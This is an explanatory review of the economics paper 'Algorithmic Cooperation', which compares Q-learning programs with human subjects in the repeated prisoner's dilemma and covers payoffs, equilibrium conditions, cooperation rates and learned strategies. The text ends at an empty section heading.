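# "Algorithmic Cooperation": Q-learning agents and humans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

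## What did the study compare, and how?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. If the same two players play repeatedly, even selfish players can have a reason to cooperate, because either can punish a defection in later rounds. Economists have studied how people play this repeated version in laboratory experiments since the 1970s. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of self-learning computer programs play the same games to find out whether the programs cooperate more or less than people do, and what strategies they use.

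The interest comes partly from earlier market simulations, which found that programs of this type can learn to keep prices high together, a form of cooperation at customers' expense. Kasberger and colleagues argue that such findings mean little without a human benchmark, because a cooperation rate of 40 per cent among programs may be high or low depending on what people do facing the same payoffs.

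Bernhard Kasberger, Simon Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Tobias Werner are economists. Their paper, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), first appeared on the working-paper site SSRN on 21 March 2023, and they revised it that July. The July version (Kasberger and colleagues, 2023) began with the factors that affect both people and programs, counted the programs' memory among the main things varied, and added an extension in which ChatGPT played the games. The May 2024 version in the CESifo working-paper series (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) kept the short title. The June 2026 version, a discussion paper of the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), drops the ChatGPT games, adds "A Comparison with Human Play in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" to the title, and begins with the gap between humans and programs. The journal *Games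 and Economic Behavior* has published the paper in volume 159, according to *Simon Martin*, his author page in the economics bibliography RePEc.

### The game

In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their points depend on both choices, and only the reward for mutual cooperation, R, varies between versions of the game.

| Points for you | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
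|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

R, the number of points each player earns when both cooperate, is 32, 40 or 48. A player who defects earns 50 instead of R if the other cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. Two players who meet once and care only about their own points will therefore both defect and earn 25 each, although both would earn more by cooperating. Every value of R is also above 31, the average of 50 and 12, so taking turns exploiting each other earns players less than cooperating every round.

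The second variable is the discount factor δ, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's, which is set to 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95. In the programs, δ is a number in the learning rule, while for human subjects it is the chance that the game continues after each round. When δ was 0.95, the instructions compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die after each round and stopping the game on a 20. The two versions of δ are equivalent for a player who cares only about expected points. A complete repeated game between the same two players is called a supergame, and for people it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which gives 2, 4, 10 or 20 rounds.

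The study combines three rewards with four discount factors, giving twelve treatments. These range from a game with hardly any reason to cooperate to one in which defecting gains two points immediately but risks losing 23 points in each later round.

### When cooperation can pay

A player who follows the always-defect strategy defects in every round. If both players follow it, neither can gain by switching, because cooperating with a partner who defects regardless only loses points. This is true after every history of play, so the pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it is one at every δ. Repetition can add other equilibria, but it never rules out mutual defection.

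Grim trigger is the usual test for whether a cooperative one exists. In the version used here, a player starts by cooperating and cooperates again only after a round in which both cooperated. Between two such players, a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who never defects earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total once later rounds carry their discount. A player who defects earns 50 once and 25 ever after, worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

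δ ≥ (50 − R)/25.

The threshold for δ is 0.72 when R = 32, 0.40 when R = 40 and 0.08 when R = 48. Of the twelve treatments, only the one with R = 32 and δ = 0.50 falls below its threshold.

Even when cooperation can be an equilibrium, always defecting is one too, so a player has to guess which one the partner will follow. A player who opens with cooperation against a partner who always defects earns 12 points in the first round instead of 25. Whether to risk those 13 points depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate.

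Take R = 40 and δ = 0.75, and suppose that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and always defect otherwise. The discounted totals are then:

| Your strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Grim trigger gains 35 points if the partner is a cooperator and loses 13 if not. It breaks even when 35p = 13(1 − p), so p = 13/48, or 0.271. A player who thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 27 per cent should cooperate. Economists call this break-even probability the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. The larger it is, the more confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile.

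A related criterion, risk dominance, fixes p at one half. Grim trigger is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. With these payoffs, that requires δ ≥ (63 − R)/38, or 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three rewards. The appendix to the 2026 paper gives the basin for every treatment; an entry below 0.5 means grim trigger is risk-dominant.

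| Basin of always defect | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.383 |
| δ = 0.75 | 0.813 | 0.271 | 0.163 |
| δ = 0.90 | 0.224 | 0.094 | 0.060 |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

The entry of 1.000 is a convention for the treatment in which grim trigger is not an equilibrium. The calculation assumes that only two strategies exist, although both the people and the programs could use others. It is still useful, because Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's 2018 survey of the human experiments found that people cooperate less as the basin grows.

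### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each program stores everything it learns in a table of these estimates, called the Q-matrix. In the baseline, a program can base its action only on the previous round (memory k = 1), so there are four possible situations: both cooperated, only this program did, only its partner did, or neither did. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each action (cooperate or defect), so it holds eight estimates.

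When a program is not experimenting, it finds the row for what just happened and takes the action with the higher number. After the round it corrects the one cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α (0.15 at baseline) sets how strongly the latest payoff changes an estimate. "The next row" is the row for the round that has just finished, so the correction combines the points earned in that round with the program's estimate of the resulting situation's value.

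Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Let R = 40 and δ = 0.90, and suppose that after a round of mutual defection a program's table holds 260 for cooperating and 258 for defecting. The program cooperates. Its partner defects, so the program earns 12 and lands in the row "only this program cooperated", where the higher entry is, say, 240. The new estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is

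0.85 × 260 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.90 × 240) = 255.2.

That is below 258, so a single defection by the partner has switched the program's preferred action in this row to defection, which it will choose the next time it is here. If the partner had also cooperated, the program would have earned 40 and moved to the row for mutual cooperation. With 300 as the higher entry in that row, the estimate would have risen to 267.5.

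Neither program's table represents the partner as another learner. Each program treats its partner as part of the environment, even though that environment changes whenever the partner updates its own table.

A program that always took the action with the higher number might never find out what the alternative is worth. So in round t, with probability e^(−βt), it ignores the table and picks an action by the equivalent of a coin toss. Early on nearly every move is random; later almost none is. The constant β sets how fast this exploration fades, but the authors describe it through a more readable quantity, the exploration level ν: the expected number of times each cell of the Q-matrix is tried purely at random during training. For a program with a one-round memory,

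ν = 1 / [32 × (1 − e^(−3β))].

The baseline of ν = 20 corresponds to β = 0.000521. At this level, the chance of a random move halves about every 1,300 rounds and falls to roughly 0.5 per cent by round 10,000. At ν = 1,000, the highest level in the study, the chance halves about every 67,000 rounds and is still about 90 per cent at round 10,000. Over all of training, a program makes about 1,900 random moves at the baseline and about 96,000 at the highest level.

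The baseline settings (k = 1, α = 0.15, ν = 20) come from a 2020 study of pricing programs by Emilio Calvano and co-authors. Kasberger and colleagues also tried memories of two and three rounds, five learning rates between 0.05 and 0.25, and five exploration levels between 4 and 1,000. The table grows to 16 rows with a two-round memory and 64 with a three-round memory, so they made exploration fade more slowly for longer memories, holding ν constant across memory lengths. Otherwise, programs with longer memories would have tested each option less often.

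### Training and scoring

Each run starts with two new programs. Every cell of their tables begins at 6/(1 − δ) plus a small random amount, which is lower than anything the game can yield, since the lowest payoff is 12 a round. "Algorithmic Cooperation" also repeats the baseline with five other starting points, some with much higher values.

The two programs then play each other without a break. Training stops when neither has changed its preferred action in any row for 10^8 rounds (100 million), or after 10^9 rounds in all. The baseline needs far fewer rounds, because its exploration practically ends within a few tens of thousands. "Algorithmic Cooperation" sets the limit for the slowest case, a three-round memory with ν = 1,000, and applies it everywhere so that the settings stay comparable.

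The same two programs then play another 1,000 rounds from where they stopped, with their tables frozen and no random moves. The run's cooperation rate is the share of cooperative choices in these rounds. Since both players follow fixed rules, each pair repeats a short cycle of moves, and the rate measures how much cooperation that cycle contains. Kasberger and colleagues did 1,000 runs for each combination of settings and treatment, 900,000 in total.

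### The human sessions

For eight of the twelve treatments, "Algorithmic Cooperation" takes its laboratory data from earlier experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette, by Riccardo Ghidoni and Sigrid Suetens, and by Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha. These eight are all the treatments with δ of 0.50 or 0.75, plus those with the lowest reward (R) at δ of 0.90 and 0.95. Nobody had yet run the other four, with R of 40 or 48 and δ of 0.90 or 0.95, where cooperation looks most attractive.

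Kasberger and colleagues filled that gap with 240 participants at laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam between December 2022 and May 2023, after preregistering their design and their hypotheses about human behaviour. They modelled the instructions on the earlier experiments. Participants read the payoff table, which gave the two actions the neutral names A and B, and took a short quiz on the points and the chance that a game would end. They then played as many supergames as they could start within two hours, up to 15. Each participant kept the same partner throughout a supergame, and the computer then drew a new partner from the same group of ten. Participants were paid 4 euros plus one euro for every 40 points they earned in one supergame, chosen at random at the end. They received 22.54 euros on average.

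People in the same group of ten influence one another, so "Algorithmic Cooperation" counts each group, rather than each person, as one independent observation. Each treatment has between 6 and 11 groups, compared with 1,000 runs for the programs, so the human averages are much less certain.

### Where the two sides differ

The human and program experiments use the same payoffs and discount factors but differ in many other ways. People know the rules before the first round and have a lifetime of experience dealing with others, while a program has to learn even the payoffs by trial and error. The difference in when measurement starts matters more for interpreting the results. The human cooperation rate averages over all rounds of all supergames, including those in which participants were still learning how to play, whereas a program's rate excludes everything it did while learning. People also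 keep making mistakes and experimenting until the end of the session, while the programs have stopped doing both before their cooperation is measured.

Human subjects in the laboratory also change partners, meeting a new one up to fourteen times in an afternoon, while each program is trained and scored with the same partner. Keeping the same partner is standard in research on pricing programs, and it is a fair picture of two firms whose software competes in the same market every day.

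Kasberger and colleagues ran two variants to find out how much this matters. In one, the same two programs play many separate supergames of random length, and the Q-matrix includes an explicit starting situation for the first round of each. In the other, ten programs form a group and change partners after every supergame, as the human subjects do. This stranger matching is closer to the human experiments, but training takes longer because all ten programs have to settle before it can end, and the researchers accept that the longer training may explain some of the difference in outcomes. In both variants, the programs are still scored only after they finish learning. The researchers report human cooperation separately for the first and last supergame only for their own four treatments.

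## Who cooperates more, and under what conditions?

In all twelve games, people cooperated more than the programs did at their baseline settings. The table shows the average cooperation rates that Kasberger and colleagues report, as a percentage of all choices. The human lead is in percentage points, and the last column shows whether it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| δ | R | Humans | Programs | Human lead | Significant? |
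|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 8 | yes |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 21 | yes |
| 0.50 | 48 | 45.1 | 2.8 | 42 | yes |
| 0.75 | 32 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 19 | yes |
| 0.75 | 40 | 59.6 | 0.35 | 59 | yes |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68.2 | 31.1 | 37 | yes |
| 0.90 | 32 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 27 | yes |
| 0.90 | 40 | 79.7 | 39.1 | 41 | no |
| 0.90 | 48 | 88.9 | 66.1 | 23 | no |
| 0.95 | 32 | 51.6 | 37.8 | 14 | no |
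| 0.95 | 40 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 27 | no |
| 0.95 | 48 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 28 | yes |

The gap between people and programs is largest, at 59 percentage points, when R = 40 and δ = 0.75. People cooperated in about 60 per cent of their choices in that game, and the programs in 0.35 per cent, the rate that three or four fully cooperative runs in a thousand would produce. Cooperation is a reasonable choice there because the basin of attraction of always defect is only 0.271. The gap is smallest in the one game where grim trigger is not an equilibrium, because people mostly defected there too.

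The programs and humans both cooperate more as R or δ rises, except when δ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 at R = 48. The programs' rate then falls by six points because more of them learn win-shift-lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only every other round when both players use it. The human rate falls by only one point, which is too little to interpret with six groups in each game.

Kasberger and colleagues write that program cooperation does not exceed 60 per cent even in the most favourable games, but their appendix gives 66 per cent for R = 48 and δ = 0.90. The 60 per cent claim also appears in the July 2023 version and is probably left over from it. In that version they averaged the rates over programs with memories of one, two and three rounds, and the highest average was 59 per cent. The 2026 chart shows only programs with a one-round memory.

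### Why a 41-point gap can be insignificant

The humans' 41-point lead at R = 40 and δ = 0.90 is not significant, while the programs' 2-point lead in a high-exploration setting (described below) is significant at the 0.1 per cent level. This is because the Mann-Whitney U test ignores the size of a gap. It ranks the observations from both sides together and checks whether one side's tend to rank higher. Each game has 1,000 program runs but only 6 to 11 human groups.

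In effect, the test pairs every human group with every program run and counts how often the human group cooperated more. If humans and programs did not differ, this would happen in about half of the pairs. With only six human groups, the share must exceed roughly 70 per cent for the result to be significant.

At R = 40 and δ = 0.90, the Q-learning runs average 39 per cent cooperation, with a standard deviation of 45 points. That is close to the largest spread possible with this average, so most runs must have ended near either full cooperation or none. The runs near full cooperation cooperate more than the human groups, which average 80 per cent and differ little from one another. If 35 per cent of runs ended near full cooperation, the human group would have the higher rate in only 65 per cent of comparisons between a group and a run, and six groups are too few to distinguish that from chance.

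The 2-point lead is the same effect in reverse. Suppose five in six runs reach full cooperation and the rest none. The programs then average 83 per cent, about the same as humans in that game, but win most of the pairings. A split like this would explain the result, but the paper does not give the spread of outcomes at that setting.

The four statistically insignificant gaps in the table are weak evidence that people and programs cooperate equally in those games, because the averages differ by 14 to 41 points and there are too few human groups to draw a stronger conclusion.

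### Exploration works in both directions

The programs' rates depend heavily on how much they explore during training. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the exploration level ν from 20 to 1,000, cooperation at R = 40 and δ = 0.90 fell from 39 to about 20 per cent. At the same reward and δ = 0.95, it rose from 55 to about 85 per cent. (The high-exploration rates here come from subtracting the published gaps from the human averages.)

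The other games follow the same pattern. At δ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 38 to 8 per cent when R = 32 and rose from 60 to 91 per cent when R = 48. The programs' average cooperation rate across all twelve games rose only from 25 to 26 per cent. Heavy exploration concentrated cooperation in the three games where it is most rewarding and removed most of it elsewhere.

The paper does not fully explain this reversal. One plausible reason is that defection earns more against a partner who moves at random. At R = 40, against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting earns 37.5 points a round on average and cooperating earns 26, and neither choice affects the partner's next random move. A long random phase would therefore teach both programs to defect. It would also give them more opportunities to reach mutual cooperation by chance as the randomness fades, and where R and δ are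 high enough, mutual cooperation may be valuable enough for them to continue it.

### Where the programs come out ahead

At ν = 1,000 and δ = 0.95, programs with a one-round memory cooperated more than people in two games, by 2 points at R = 40 and by 4 points at R = 48. Programs with a two-round memory cooperated more than people in the same two games, by 14 and 12 points, and in a third game with δ = 0.90 and R = 48, by 11 points. With a three-round memory, the differences in these three games were 8, 12 and 5 points. All of these differences are significant.

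However, they compare fully trained programs with people who were partly still learning. The human averages include the first supergame, in which participants cooperated about 70 per cent of the time. For the four games that Kasberger and colleagues ran themselves, the appendix also gives the human rate in the last supergame, which is a fairer match for a trained program. The next table compares these rates with those of the high-exploration programs, rounded to whole percentages.

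| Game | Humans, all supergames | Humans, last supergame | Programs, k = 1 | Programs, k = 2 | Programs, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, δ = 0.90 | 80 | 86 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.90 | 89 | 99 | 81 | 100 | 94 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 83 | 93 | 85 | 97 | 91 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 88 | 93 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Compared with experienced people, programs with a one-round memory no longer lead. They are 8 points behind at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, and 2 points behind at R = 48. Programs with a two-round memory stay ahead in their three games, but their lead shrinks from 11–14 points to 1–7. Those with a three-round memory keep a lead only at R = 48 and δ = 0.95. These comparisons use published averages without a significance test, and a single supergame is a much smaller sample than a whole session.

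Experience also widens the human lead over the baseline programs in these four games, from 23–41 points to 33–47. It might narrow the lead in the eight older games, but the paper doesn't break those results down by experience. Some of the human cooperation at low R and δ could come from beginners who had not yet learned that cooperating rarely benefits them there.

### Learning rate, memory and starting values

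The learning rate α has little effect on cooperation on average. In the regressions in "Algorithmic Cooperation", raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 increases cooperation by about 2 points among programs with a one-round memory, but reduces it by about 2 points when programs with longer memories are included. The effect can be much larger in individual games. At R = 40 and δ = 0.90, the programs cooperate more at the baseline α of 0.15 (39 per cent) than at 0.05 (about 16 per cent) or 0.25 (about 20 per cent).

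At baseline exploration, Q-learning agents with longer memories cooperate less. On average, their cooperation is 3 points lower with two rounds of memory than with one, and 7 points lower with three. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, it falls from 60 per cent with one round to 49 with two and 46 with three. People still cooperate more than the agents in all twelve games, and the difference is significant in eleven games when the agents remember two rounds and in all twelve when they remember three. Over all settings of α and ν together, memory length changes cooperation by about one point or less.

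The Q-table's starting values matter mainly in the games with δ = 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues tried five alternatives to their low starting values. The most optimistic sets every cell to the value of exploiting a cooperative partner forever. At δ = 0.95, it raised cooperation from 55 to 71 per cent for R = 40 and from 60 to 75 per cent for R = 48. People still cooperated more than the programs in every game under all five alternatives, but under four of them the difference at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 was no longer significant. Under the same four, the programs' cooperation no longer fell between δ = 0.90 and δ = 0.95, so that fall seems to depend on low starting values.

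Another check kept the chance of a random move at 5 per cent or more throughout training, to make the programs more like people. Cooperation reached 92 per cent at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, significantly above the human average of 88, but only 3 per cent at R = 40 and δ = 0.90. The appendix describes this run as having baseline exploration, but its exploration fades at the rate the appendix lists for ν = 450, so it is better read as another high-exploration case. Its results fit the pattern at ν = 1,000.

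In their broadest check, Kasberger and colleagues compared people with the programs under all 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration level and memory. For every combination, the human lead averaged between 20 and 50 points across the twelve games, and people were ahead in at least nine of them. A designer who knew which game the programs would face could tune them to beat the human average in a few favourable games, but no setting in the study did so in all twelve.

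### Changing partners

All these rates come from programs that kept the same partner throughout training. When the same two programs instead played many separate supergames, their cooperation rates changed little. But with stranger matching in groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48.

People's lead over the programs in cooperation grows much larger when the programs are matched the same way people were in the laboratories. At R = 48 and δ = 0.90, people cooperated 89 per cent of the time and the programs less than 10 per cent.

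Kasberger and colleagues report both matching checks only at the baseline settings, so the checks do not cover the one result that favours the programs, their lead at ν = 1,000. High-exploration programs might still cooperate when their partners change, or their lead might depend on keeping the same partner throughout training.

### From shared causes to a human lead

The paper's main message has changed since 2023, although most of its numbers have not. In the July 2023 abstract, Kasberger and colleagues began with the causes of cooperation that humans and algorithms share, and mentioned only at the end that algorithms cooperate less than humans where cooperation is very risky or cannot be an equilibrium. In that version's introduction, they wrote that they had found "no unambiguous answer" to whether algorithms outperform humans. The May 2024 abstract still began with what determines cooperation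 and what forms it takes. Only the 2026 abstract begins with the finding that humans cooperate more than algorithms.

The regression estimates for the baseline exploration and learning rates are identical to two decimal places in the 2023 and 2026 versions, so new data do not explain the change in message. The two messages are also compatible, since the same conditions can make both Q-learning agents and humans cooperate more while one group still cooperates much less than the other.

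The 2026 paper still provides evidence that cooperation has shared causes in programs and people. At those baseline rates, each extra point of R is associated with 1.5 percentage points more cooperation among the programs, and each increase of 0.1 in δ with 9.5 percentage points more. Cooperation also falls as the basin of attraction of always defect grows, as it does among people. But the programs need much stronger incentives to cooperate than people do. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger is risk-dominant, which is usually associated with substantial human cooperation, but the programs almost always defect.

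Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better in such games because they can act deliberately, can infer each other's intentions, and have spent their lives learning to cooperate. The experiments do not test that explanation.

### Other comparisons with human data

Two other projects have compared Q-learning programs with people, and both looked mainly at whether cooperation follows the same pattern. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of programs with a one-round memory in a wide range of games, with a constant 1 to 10 per cent chance of a random move. He compared their cooperation with that of people in 24 laboratory treatments from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. For people, he used the share who cooperated in the first round of their seventh supergame, and its correlation with the programs' cooperation was above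 0.8.

This is consistent with people cooperating much more, because a correlation stays the same if one side cooperates 30 points less everywhere. The two columns of rates in the first table above have a correlation of 0.87, even though people cooperate more in every row.

Schaefer's figures for programs also differ from ordinary cooperation rates. They give the share of program pairs whose strategies restore cooperation after mutual defection and do not let one player exploit the other more than half the time. A pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection counts in full, although it cooperates in only half the rounds, while a pair of grim-trigger players does not count. Schaefer also matched each laboratory treatment with the 100 most similar simulated cases, as measured by two indices of the incentive to cooperate, rather than running the programs in the exact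 laboratory games.

One of these indices is meant to improve on the basin of attraction. The basin gives the tipping point between cooperation and defection. Schaefer's index also uses how strongly play is drawn to each outcome once it has left that point. It was better than the basin at predicting where his programs would begin to cooperate. For people, the two measures disagreed in only one of the 24 treatments. Fewer than half the participants cooperated in that treatment, as his index predicted, but one treatment is not enough to show which measure is better.

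The other project is by Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson. With Taylor Weidman, they had studied the basin of attraction in human experiments, varying the number of players to see how uncertainty about others affects cooperation (*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, 2025). According to Kasberger and colleagues, a 2023 version of that work also compared the human results with Q-learning programs. *Lab to Algorithms*, a 2024 working paper by Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson, tested the basin measure on the programs. Kasberger and colleagues report that the programs in that paper cooperated less when the basin of always defect was larger, which matches both their own results and the human evidence.

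Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson also found that programs cooperated less when they used a "synchronous" version of Q-learning, which corrects the estimate for the action the program did not take as well as the one it took. Kasberger and colleagues used only the standard rule and say that their results apply mainly to programs that use it.

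## What strategies do the programs and the humans use?

A cooperation rate of 60 per cent can mean that six pairs in ten always cooperate and the other four never do, or that most pairs cooperate every other round. To find out which, Kasberger and colleagues worked out the strategies behind the choices.

With a one-round memory, a strategy is a choice between two actions in each of four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Always defect is one of them, and four others matter most here:

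| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only you cooperated | Only your partner cooperated | Neither cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

The strategies differ most in what happens after one of two cooperating players defects once. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect once and then cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and two grim trigger players never cooperate again. Two win-shift-lose-shift players never keep cooperating, because each defects whenever both cooperated in the previous round.

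### Identifying the strategies

For programs with a one-round memory, the strategy is the action with the higher number in each row of the final Q-matrix. Some programs have a Q-matrix that matches grim trigger but finished training in a situation other than mutual cooperation. These programs will defect forever, so Kasberger and colleagues count them as always defect. A share of zero for grim trigger therefore means that no program kept cooperation going with it, although some Q-matrices matched it.

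People have no Q-matrix to read, so "Algorithmic Cooperation" estimates their strategies from their choices. It uses strategy frequency estimation, a method Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The method assumes that each player follows one strategy from a fixed list, which has 25 strategies in this study, but makes a mistake in a small share of rounds. It then searches for the strategy shares and the mistake rate that make the observed choices most likely.

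Suppose that the mistake rate is 5 per cent and that a player's moves match the tit-for-tat strategy in 19 rounds out of 20 and the always-defect strategy in 15. Tit-for-tat is then 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as likely as always-defect to have produced those moves.

The method depends on mistakes, because if two players cooperate in every round, nobody can tell whether they are following tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always cooperating. These strategies differ only after a defection. Trained programs with frozen tables make no mistakes, so Kasberger and colleagues had each pair play 50 more rounds, made one program take the wrong action in three randomly chosen rounds, and estimated the other program's strategy from its reactions. They needed this procedure for longer memories, because a table with 16 rows already allows 65,536 strategies.

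Programs with a one-round memory provide a check on the estimation method, because their strategies can also be read directly from their tables. For win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift, the estimates are within about half a percentage point of the direct reading in all twelve games. The estimates for always defect are less accurate. At R = 32 and δ = 0.90, its estimated share is 80 per cent, while the tables show 68.

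### What each side plays

The next table gives the strategy shares for programs and humans in the four most cooperative games, in per cent. The program shares come from reading the programs' strategies directly at the baseline settings. The human shares are estimates and group the variants of tit-for-tat and of grim trigger into families. The table omits rare strategies, so the rows do not add up to 100.

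| Game | Players | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | Win-shift-lose-shift | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, δ = 0.90 | Humans | 53 | 30 | under 5 | under 5 | 3 | 5 |
| | Programs | 7 | 0 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 43 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.90 | Humans | 69 | 17 | under 5 | under 5 | 8 | 0 |
| | Programs | 8 | 0 | 15 | 56 | 11 | 3 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | Humans | 83 | 12 | under 5 | under 5 | 0 | 3 |
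| | Programs | 19 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 23 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | Humans | 44 | 49 | under 5 | under 5 | 0 | 3 |
| | Programs | 6 | 0 | 10 | 64 | 7 | 3 |

The tit-for-tat and grim trigger families together account for 83 to 95 per cent of human play. The split between them is much less certain. At δ = 0.95, the grim trigger share rises from 12 per cent at R = 40 to 49 per cent at R = 48, which seems too large a jump to be a real change in behaviour. People in these games rarely faced a defection, so there is little evidence of how they would respond to one.

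Variants that need a memory of two or three rounds, such as retaliating only after two defections in a row or giving up only after three, made up between 49 and 63 per cent of human play in these games. A program with a one-round memory cannot learn these variants. However, a longer memory does not make programs play like people. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, win-shift-lose-shift and its longer versions make up 67 per cent of the strategies of programs with a two-round memory and 70 per cent of those with a three-round memory. Grim trigger does not exceed 0.1 per cent in any game.

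The longer versions also help explain why programs with longer memories cooperate less at baseline exploration. In the two-round version, a player cooperates only after two rounds of mutual defection, so a pair cooperates in one round in three instead of one in two.

Kasberger and colleagues also tested whether the strategies people use could explain the programs' behaviour. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, they had to treat 35 per cent of the programs' moves as mistakes when they limited the estimate to those strategies, compared with 1 per cent when they used the full list.

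### Why programs learn to alternate

Two win-shift-lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, each earns 48 points in one round and 25 in the next.

Either player could do better by defecting after a round of mutual defection, when the partner is about to cooperate. Defecting then earns 50 points instead of R. Both players defect in the following round either way, and the cycle starts again. The deviation therefore gains 50 − R points and loses none later, so win-shift-lose-shift is never an equilibrium in these games.

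A program keeps to the strategy only if its estimates are wrong. In the row for mutual defection, it compares R plus the discounted value of the situation "both cooperated" with 50 plus the discounted value of "only the partner cooperated". Against a win-shift-lose-shift partner, these two situations are worth the same. For cooperation to look better, the program must undervalue the second one, relative to the first, by at least (50 − R)/δ. At δ = 0.95, this gives:

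| R | Gain from defecting | Error needed | Programs playing win-shift-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 2.1 | 64% |
| 40 | 10 | 10.5 | 9% |
| 32 | 18 | 18.9 | 2% |

Kasberger and colleagues explain how such an error can arise. When both programs defect for a while, their estimates for defecting after mutual defection fall until cooperating has the higher estimate. If both switch at about the same time, both earn R, which raises the estimate for cooperating. They now alternate. A program corrects only the estimate it uses, and alternating play never reaches the situation "only the partner cooperated" except through a random move. The estimate for that situation can therefore stay at a low value left over from the period of mutual defection.

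The same reasoning helps explain why cooperation at R = 48 falls when δ rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If the neglected estimate still equals the value of permanent mutual defection, 25/(1 − δ), it is too low by 109 points at δ = 0.90 and by 224 points at δ = 0.95. The gap grows because later rounds count for more, while the error needed stays at about 2 points.

The share of programs using win-shift-lose-shift accordingly rises from 56 to 64 per cent, while the combined share using win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat or always cooperate falls from 34 to 23 per cent. If programs with those three strategies cooperated in every round and win-shift-lose-shift programs cooperated in every second round, these changes would lower cooperation by 7 percentage points, compared with the actual fall of 6.

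These calculations illustrate the authors' explanation but do not prove it, because they do not show how often programs make errors of this size. They also leave some differences unexplained. The outdated estimate would be about 14 times as far off as it needs to be both at R = 40 and δ = 0.95 and at R = 48 and δ = 0.75, yet 9 per cent of programs play win-shift-lose-shift in the first game and 38 per cent in the second.

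### When win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium

Two win-stay-lose-shift players cooperate in every round. A player who defects once earns 50 instead of R. Both then defect for one round, which earns the player 25 instead of R, and cooperation resumes. Defecting does not pay if the discounted loss is at least as large as the gain, δ(R − 25) ≥ 50 − R, or

δ ≥ (50 − R)/(R − 25).

Win-stay-lose-shift can be an equilibrium only if δ reaches a threshold, which is 0.09 for R = 48, 0.67 for R = 40 and 2.57 for R = 32. Since δ is always below 1, the strategy cannot be an equilibrium at R = 32, where a defector gains 18 points and loses at most 7.

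Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derived the same condition. For each of the sixteen one-round strategies, they solved for the Q-values that would result if both players used it, then checked whether the strategy chose the action with the higher value in every row. Only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift pass this test over a range of discount factors. Tit-for-tat fails because a player who has just been exploited does better by forgiving the partner than by starting a series of alternating defections. Much of human cooperation therefore also relies on a strategy that is not an equilibrium.

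Kasberger and colleagues write that at R = 32, δ = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, 92 per cent of the programs always defect even though win-stay-lose-shift is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. By the condition above, it is not an equilibrium in that game, so their defection is not evidence that they miss a win-stay-lose-shift equilibrium. At baseline exploration, 10 per cent of programs learn win-stay-lose-shift in this game, so heavy exploration seems to remove a strategy that was never stable. The programs do leave a cooperative equilibrium unused, but it is grim trigger, whose threshold of 0.72 is below δ.

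A longer punishment could also work at R = 32, but it requires a three-round memory. Over three rounds of mutual defection, a defector would lose 7 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about 19 points, slightly more than the 18 gained. At ν = 1,000, programs with a three-round memory cooperate more in this game (19 per cent) than those with a memory of one or two rounds (8 per cent). Longer punishment may explain the difference, but this is a guess, because the paper does not report which strategies the programs use at that setting.

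### The effect of exploration and changing partners

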